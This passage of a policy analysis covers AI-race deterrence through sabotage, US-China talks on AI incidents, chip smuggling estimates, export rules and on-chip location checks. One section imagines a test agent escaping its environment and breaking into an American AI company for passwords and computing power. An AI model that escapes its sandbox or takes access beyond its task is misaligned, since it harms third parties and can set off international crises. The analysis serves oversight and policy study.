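Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They are right that a government without a doctrine might still attack a rival that seemed close to dominance. It might even attack with less warning and more force, because it had never considered milder steps. If the government announced a policy, the rival could at least know what to expect.

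Some of the danger comes from the doctrine itself. To have sabotage ready, a state must get inside its rival's networks in peacetime, and a company that finds the intruder can't tell whether or when an attack would have come. A government that has promised to act risks looking weak if it does nothing. The threat of sabotage also makes ordinary failures suspicious, and these can happen several times a day in a large training run.

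Whether the doctrine reduces the number of attacks depends on how many mistakes it causes. Imagine a decade in which, without a doctrine, there is a 40% chance that some state bids for dominance and a 50% chance that a rival would attack it. If no state makes a bid, there is still a 2% chance of a mistaken attack. The total chance of an attack is then:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02 ≈ 21%

If an announced doctrine halves the chance of a bid to 20% but raises the chance of a response to 80%, the chance of a bid that is then attacked falls to 16%. The total chance of an attack stays below 21% only if the chance of a mistaken attack when there is no bid is under about 6.5%. A doctrine that deterred half of all bids could therefore lead to more attacks.

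### The 2026 debate over striking Chinese data centers

CNAS's August 2026 report recommends holding an exercise to work out at what point and how American officials might try to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. None of the nine recommendations in its summary calls for a strike.

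The report discusses attacks as an option. Wilkins quotes Stokes's suggestion in the report that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) omit that warning.

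Stokes reportedly went further at an online event on September 3. Guancha (观察者网), summarizing a South China Morning Post story, reported that he wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this to how earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons, working from the science to its consequences for policy. He also acknowledged that, for decades, American agencies had not been organized to obtain technical secrets by spying.

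Deciding in peacetime how much evidence would justify an attack could prevent a hasty decision in a crisis, but it could also make an attack seem like a normal policy option. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, warned in the same article that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha's headline took the phrase "utterly reckless" from his objection to attacking data centers over what they might later be used for.

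Guancha told its readers that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly still poisons the atmosphere. Its article omitted the report's warning about war. This is a small example of how a published threat can become harsher by the time it reaches the other side. If a government announced a carefully graded escalation ladder, its message might be distorted in the same way.

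### Racing or holding back

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Each races because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, and each may even launch an unfinished system to be first.

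A simple game between two states shows what the disagreement depends on. Each government values winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 60, and either a global catastrophe or domination by its rival at −100. Catastrophe is equally likely whether one state races or both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
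|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 80 | −10 | −100 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 | −50 | −100 |

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a government does better by racing whether or not its rival races, although both would prefer to hold back together. Above 20%, it does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but even at 50% it does better by racing if its rival races.

The Lowy essay uses the example of a product with a 50% chance of exploding. At that level of risk, racing is rational in this game only for a government that thinks its rival is less than about 45% likely to hold back. The essay's pessimism therefore depends on distrust between the rivals, and it ends by calling for the game to be restructured. Restraint is rational only for governments that consider the risk of catastrophe large. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds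 that adding the cumulative dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

MAIM is meant to reduce the value of racing alone. If the threat of sabotage lowered that value from the 80 in the first row to less than 60, mutual restraint could last even between governments that thought catastrophe unlikely. But sabotage that failed to stop the racing state would not help a state that held back alone.

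Leaders' beliefs about the risk are hard to judge from their public remarks. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he values winning highly, but he has also been negotiating about the dangers.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using other software. Such an agent could cause a crisis that no government intended.

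A Chinese laboratory could be testing an agent that looks for software flaws when the agent gets onto the internet through a gap in the test environment. Still working on its task, the agent might break into an American AI company for passwords or computing power it can use. American investigators would see a skilled intrusion from Chinese servers, moving towards the company's training systems, with no demand for money. This evidence would fit a state operation, and officials who had been expecting sabotage would probably conclude that it was one.

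Beijing might sincerely deny responsibility because the laboratory had not noticed the escape or was hiding it from the government. If the United States, believing China had struck first, disrupted a Chinese data center in retaliation, China's leaders would see this as an unprovoked attack.

A state could also disguise its sabotage as a runaway agent, and a developer whose own model had damaged a training run might blame a foreign power. The best evidence about an agent is the record of its instructions and actions, but that record belongs to whoever was running it. In the Chinese example, American investigators would need help from the laboratory or its government.

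*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players, acting as a committee of the president's senior security advisers, had to recommend a response to an AI-driven cyberattack.

### The Trump–Xi talks

The United States and China have started to build a channel for such incidents. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. American officials proposed a dialogue there that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

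Xi then visited the White House. The American account of the summit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue covers AI in general, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account quoted by Lonergan still calls the technology AI. It says that the countries "can continue their dialogue", prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control.

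Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's November 10 speech. Bessent said the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting that year. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, this goes well beyond the countries' 2024 agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But "involved" could mean anything from making a decision to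 approving it in seconds. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Lonergan classifies the September commitments as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. The commitments include no verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country. As she describes them, they also don't mention sabotage or red lines, the subjects the two governments most need to discuss under MAIM.

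An alert channel could still help with a runaway agent if the warning comes early. This example assumes that a quarter of serious intrusions from Chinese servers are accidents. If Beijing waits for an accusation, it will call every accident an accident, but it might also call half of the deliberate attacks accidents, so its claim would be true only 40% of the time. A warning sent before the Americans notice anything is far more believable, because it would ruin a deliberate attack. If China sent such warnings for 80% of accidents and 5% of deliberate attacks, 84% of the warnings would be about real accidents. To send one, Beijing would first have to hear about the escape from its own laboratory, whose managers might prefer to keep it quiet.

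## Tracking chips through licences, inventories and inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling AI chips like uranium, which requires knowing where every chip is. But while uranium enrichment happens in a few guarded plants, AI chips are sold commercially and shipped by the million, and each passes through several companies before anyone switches it on.

### From factory to scrap

Nvidia designs its chips, and contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Nvidia sells them to computer makers, which add other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centers or cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this supply chain "very complicated" at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia knows which computer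 maker bought a chip, but it may never hear about a later resale. The computer maker knows its customer, but that customer may be a middleman.

| Stage | Who knows where the chip is | What *Superintelligence Strategy* would add |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Manufacturer and chip designer | Nothing specific |
| Sale | Chip designer, computer maker and buyer | A licence naming the chips, the recipient and planned transfers |
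| Resale or move | Old and new owners | Notice to the authorities |
| Use | Data center operator | Inspections and cameras |
| Retirement | Last owner, perhaps a recycler | Officially verified disposal |

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, companies with a strong compliance record could avoid the licence if they reported every resale and relocation. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would help confirm that the machines had stayed in place. Anyone caught with unauthorized chips could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

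These measures depend on one another. An inspector who can't find a chip needs a record of transfers to tell whether someone has smuggled it or sent it to another building. A camera can show that a rack has stayed put, but not that the original chips are still inside. Without verified disposal, an owner could declare working chips broken and sell them.

### American rules in December 2026

American law controls the export of AI chips but not their ownership. A company in Texas can buy thousands of them and move them to Ohio without telling the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

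In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A year later, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began to judge applications case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The Trump administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

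Sales to the overseas branches of Chinese companies were a large gap in export controls. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that selling high-end chips to these branches requires a licence, but it let buyers keep using chips they already had. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, takes the guidance as a sign that American firms may have made such sales illegally for more than a year.

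A broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar exemption, but would base it on a company's record rather than its nationality.

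The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence is required when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would draw around one megawatt. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, even if the chips have changed hands since the original export.

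This comes closer to tracking a chip throughout its life but falls well short of the proposed registry. BIS will learn about transactions that need a licence or a report, but not every time a chip moves. The export rules contain no general requirement for cameras or for proof that a retired chip no longer works.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. The act would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. Depending on what the Commerce Department chose, this could mean inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Laiba Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security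 Act* (2026) that the bill gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and calls only for "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for and so cheat much more easily than random ones.

### How many inspectors there are

BIS monitors what happens to exported goods through end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, for everything from machine tools to computers. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. There were just 12 of these officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), which works out to roughly 135 checks each a year.

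The agency has grown since then. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. A year earlier, BIS (2025) had reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

Licensing is also under strain. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, attributes a fall of about a quarter in the number of licences processed to staff turnover of nearly 20% and months-long reviews. BIS's annual report suggests less strain, with about 30,500 applications in 2025 and an average wait of 62 days, compared with 60 the year before. Neither figure includes the extra applications that the November rule will bring.

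The staff needed for inspections depends more on the number of data centers than on the number of chips, because inspectors visit buildings and large buildings hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, but if 500 foreign data centers each needed four visits a year, the 2,000 visits would take 15 officers at the 2025 pace. Auditing a hall full of servers probably takes longer than confirming that a machine tool arrived, so the number of officers needed might be several times higher. Even then, the staff Kessler requested could cover much of the job if they had little else to do.

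Inspectors need not examine every server either. If a fraction *m* of the servers on an inventory is missing and an inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of noticing that something is wrong is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

| Share of servers missing | Servers to check for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 37% | 7 |

The last row matches the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector with the import records could have found a discrepancy by looking for seven servers.

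The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list, can enter every site and can tell a listed server from a substitute. American officials often don't have such a list or access to every site. Even so, Dunlap, a former BIS agent, thinks paperwork and end-use checks are a more realistic way to trace chips than features built into them. He told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that such features would produce many false alarms.

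### The smuggling cases

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips.

The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the main buyer lacked the capacity to store or use most of what it ordered, and that brokers sent most of the rest on to China. A visit before shipment might have exposed this, but sales to most of Southeast Asia needed no licence at the time, so BIS had no application to check.

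Other cases are far smaller. The table uses Epoch AI's chip counts, and the charges in most of these cases remain allegations.

| American case | Chips | Route to China | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000, half of them B200s | Southeast Asian front companies | Charges in March 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | From Texas with false shipping papers | Guilty plea in 2025 |
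| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 H100s | From California through Singapore and Malaysia | Charges in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | From Florida through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges in November 2025 |

The three small cases began with purchases inside the United States, which need no licence, so a registry limited to exports would not have recorded the first transaction in each. Singapore has brought its own cases, which involve about 15,600 H100s by Epoch AI's count.

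The Megaspeed case differs because its main evidence is the gap of 50,000 chips between imports and Nvidia's inventory. Nuclear inspectors call such a gap "material unaccounted for" and treat it as a reason to investigate, since bad records or equipment in transit can also cause one. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

A single inspection can prove little about whether chips have been diverted. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted to China.

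### Huang's Senate testimony

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were taking its best chips to China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that, "regretfully", he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment.

Huang's account of Megaspeed shows how limited a seller's powers are. He learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether the company was diverting chips. Nvidia became suspicious itself after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. A seller can threaten to withhold future chips, but it can't force a buyer to let it inspect the ones it has already sold. A government could make access for inspections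 a condition of the licence.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That claim leaves open how hard the company looked for diversion. He writes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and lists several changes, including a chief compliance officer, a head of global intelligence and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips.

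Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it hurts his company, but it is little help in estimating the scale. He gave no figure in his statement, and he told senators that Nvidia, like them, was learning about Megaspeed's possible partners from media reports.

### How many chips have reached China

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

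One way to estimate chip smuggling into China starts with known allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of this. Epoch AI adjusts the figure down for allegations that may be false or overstated and up for undetected smuggling. Assuming half of the alleged chips reached China, the total is about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. The detection rate is the most important number in the calculation, and Epoch AI's central guess of 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

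The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150, according to Epoch AI) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. This gives a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on some of the same reported deals. Averaging them also makes the final range narrower than either method's own, which may overstate how much anyone knows.

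Other researchers reached broadly similar results. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

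Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because countries often record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, such as transit through a third port.

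The table compares Epoch AI's estimate with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide, and with Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center.

| Epoch AI's estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5% | 20% |
| Median | 660,000 | 3% | 45% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 8% | 108% |

Three percent is a small amount for the seller but a large supply for the buyer. David Feith's Hudson Institute article cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.9 million Nvidia B300s, or about 17 million H100s. At that pace, the median estimate of smuggled chips equals two weeks' output. The same source expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 155,000 to 400,000 H100s in 2026, less than Epoch AI's central estimate of 480,000 smuggled into China in 2025 alone.

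The chips are dispersed, however, and may belong to hundreds of buyers. The comparison with Colossus 2 shows only their quantity and does not imply that China has a secret site of that size.

### Terrorists and pariah states

Almost all of this evidence concerns companies in China, and there is very little public evidence about the rogue actors the nonproliferation proposal is mainly meant to stop. None of the cases above involves a terrorist group, Iran or North Korea, but this is weak evidence that such actors are not obtaining chips, because Epoch AI and CNAS looked only for chips going to China.

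American rules do cover such buyers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the jurisdictions restricted under the January 2026 policy include Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as well as China and Russia. Sanctioned countries also have experience smuggling other goods. BIS's annual report includes convictions over aircraft parts for Venezuela and a precision grinding machine for Russia.

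The methods that reveal smuggling to China would probably miss a small group buying chips. A purchase of 64 chips, or eight servers, is one ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. It would not show up in trade statistics or leave a noticeable gap in a large company's inventory. Chinese dealers have sold chips in such quantities, and Epoch AI's list includes a merchant with 60 chips and a student with six. So few chips may not be enough to do serious harm.

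China's market is therefore a possible source of chips for rogue actors as well as a destination for smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that it has received about 466,000 chips that no American registry could track any further. China may also want to keep chips from terrorists, but Beijing has little reason to share an accurate inventory with the United States, which would use it to identify companies that had bought smuggled chips and cut off their supply.

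## Location checks and remote locks built into chips

Inspectors see a chip only during a visit, and between visits a register depends on what owners choose to report. But AI chips normally work over a network, so a manufacturer or government could check on them remotely at any time and, with more control over the hardware, switch them off.

### Timing a reply

A location check measures how long a message takes to travel to a chip and back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an exchange between the chip and a "landmark" server, a trusted computer in a known place.

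1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the server over the internet, and the server sends it a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that no other chip has, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

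The challenge has to be unpredictable, or somebody could prepare the reply and send it early. Since no signal outruns light, the last step is:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond (ms) through empty space and about 200 km through optical fiber. If a chip's reply arrives 10 ms after the request was sent, the signal spent at most 5 ms traveling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender, or about 1,000 km if the messages went through fiber. The larger figure is the safe one because radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light.

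Suppose the server is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok are all within 1,500 km, but the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and the mainland is farther. A 10 ms reply would therefore show that the chip was not in mainland China, but not which Southeast Asian country it was in.

Congestion, an indirect route or a deliberate pause can delay a chip's reply and make the chip seem farther away, but no reply can travel faster than light. The server can therefore send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. The owner must prove where the chip is. A chip passes if it answers a server in its declared city within a few milliseconds, while a slow reply leaves its location unproven.

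This guarantee applies only to the maximum distance. Cables bend and routers add delays, so a closer estimate requires an assumption about how quickly signals usually cover the route. If the real connection is faster than assumed, the chip will look nearer than it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses unusually fast private links as one of the weaknesses.

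### Using several servers

Each server's measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside every circle. Singapore and Bangkok are about 1,430 km apart. If servers in both cities get replies in 6 ms, the chip is within 900 km of each, and the circles overlap in an area up to 370 km wide and 1,100 km long. That area includes parts of southern Thailand and northern Malaysia. A third server closer to the chip would shrink the area.

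The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm supports location checks, says the checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles at best, a figure it attributes, via another outlet, to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a brief unexplained delay would spoil the measurement.

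Both figures are estimates, and no measured accuracy from a trial seems to be public. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 but don't give its accuracy. The check can usually show which country a chip is in, but even if accurate to 20 miles, it could not reliably tell neighboring data centers apart or distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

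### Weak points of the method

The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone with a copy could answer from a permitted country while the chip ran somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the timings directly. They suggest registering each chip at a declared site and placing more landmark servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

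The check also works only when the chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect a chip disappearing from a warehouse. It does not identify the user either. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, the chip's location would not change.

Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as high, since it can be useful even if it can be evaded. That seems reasonable for the smuggling known so far. The Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number labels, and a replica cannot sign a cryptographic challenge. An intelligence service, however, is much more likely than a broker to succeed in copying keys or manipulating a network.

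Location checks would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even the higher annual figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal 2027. The checks could run continuously, and inspectors could visit when one produced an odd result.

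### Licences, connection limits and seals

A location check is one of several controls that manufacturers could build into chips, and the others are at very different stages.

| Feature | Status in December 2026 | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nvidia has software; researchers have an H100 prototype | An update could add it to some models |
| Remote attestation | In commercial use | Only on models with suitable built-in keys |
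| Expiring licence | Proposed | Perhaps by an update, if owners can't undo it |
| Limits on which chips may connect | Proposed | New hardware would probably be necessary |
| Tamper-evident packaging | In use on nuclear inspectors' cameras; proposed for AI chips | Someone would have to fit it by hand |

Remote attestation is a cryptographic check that lets a chip prove its identity and state to a distant party. The chip signs a fresh challenge together with a fingerprint of its firmware. The other party checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a first check and attestation to confirm that a powered-on chip is genuine. Attestation does not reveal what the chip is calculating. Learning that would require the workload checks described earlier.

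An expiring licence would go further by letting a chip run only while it held a signed permission with an end date. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a stolen chip, which would stop when the licence expired, without a shutdown command.

With 30-day licences, a stolen chip could keep running for up to 30 days, and a lawful chip that renewed daily could keep running for about that long if the licensing service failed. Weekly licences would stop stolen chips sooner but would give lawful owners only a week to fix a fault or overturn a wrongful refusal.

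Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, has sought such a control since 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring chips to have licences to operate, which would be checked before a chip could connect.

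Limits on connections between chips would target large clusters. Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with chips on an approved list, so a buyer who gathered a few hundred from different dealers could not combine them for a large training run. Each chip could still run a small model by itself. The limit would inconvenience lawful owners when they replace broken parts or rearrange their clusters.

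If a lock is added through a firmware update, the chip's owner might remove it by restoring the old firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. An update that only reports a chip's location is easier to introduce, since a lawful owner has less reason to remove it.

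Tamper-evident packaging shows when someone has opened a device, but an inspector has to look at it. A more complex version would erase the chip's key when it detected an intrusion, so that the chip could no longer pass attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses FlexHEG, a proposed design that pairs the AI chip with a secure processor. If FlexHEG existed, adding location checks would probably take less than a year. A strong version of FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because the processor could enforce agreed rules wherever the chip was.

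Older chips could be checked without an update. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or a similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff would still have to watch for replicas and swapped labels, and BIS would need a central register of owners, which it does not have.

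### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the health and location of their chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software infers location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and does not use GPS. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the software would show which country or region a chip is in. It would support Blackwell chips first, and Nvidia was considering support for older generations.

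Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was originally optional. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as SpaceXAI lists for its first cluster at Colossus 2, so the software still doesn't monitor most of the world's AI chips.

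Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H100 prototype suggests that at least some older chips could do more than Nvidia offers. Until Nvidia extends support to older chips, many of those in the smuggling cases would be outside the system.

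A Chinese buyer of smuggled chips would have no reason to install the software, but the missing reports could still help expose the smuggling. If Nvidia knows that a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and only 6,000 report from its data centers, it can ask about the rest. In the Megaspeed case, this comparison might have revealed such a gap much earlier.

Some chips will stop reporting for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory faults. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. A dishonest owner might pass off a few hundred missing chips as broken, but not tens of thousands.

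### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among options that include location checks and inspections.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measures were not yet law on December 5, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

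The other two bills would restrict supply directly. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

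Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Location checks are usually accurate enough to identify the country. The act's wording is a bigger limitation, because it covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Unless manufacturers put the mechanism in every chip, smugglers could still buy chips without it inside the United States, as they did in several of the earlier cases.

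In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to require its own location software, which makes his account more plausible.

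The act's one-year deadline seems achievable for a basic check. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald now include delay-based checks among methods that could be ready in about a year. A secure lock would probably take longer because it might need new chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe adding location functions to firmware as a well-defined technical task and enforcing export controls as a much messier one. Progress so far supports that distinction, since Nvidia built its software before Congress had settled the rules.

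### China's fear of a backdoor

China objects to such mechanisms even in chips it can buy legally. In summer 2025, its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed functions for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The quoted passage does not identify the experts or give technical evidence.

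Nvidia has denied this more than once. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company's assurance that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should not have them, because a hidden control for one party is a weakness that others can find.

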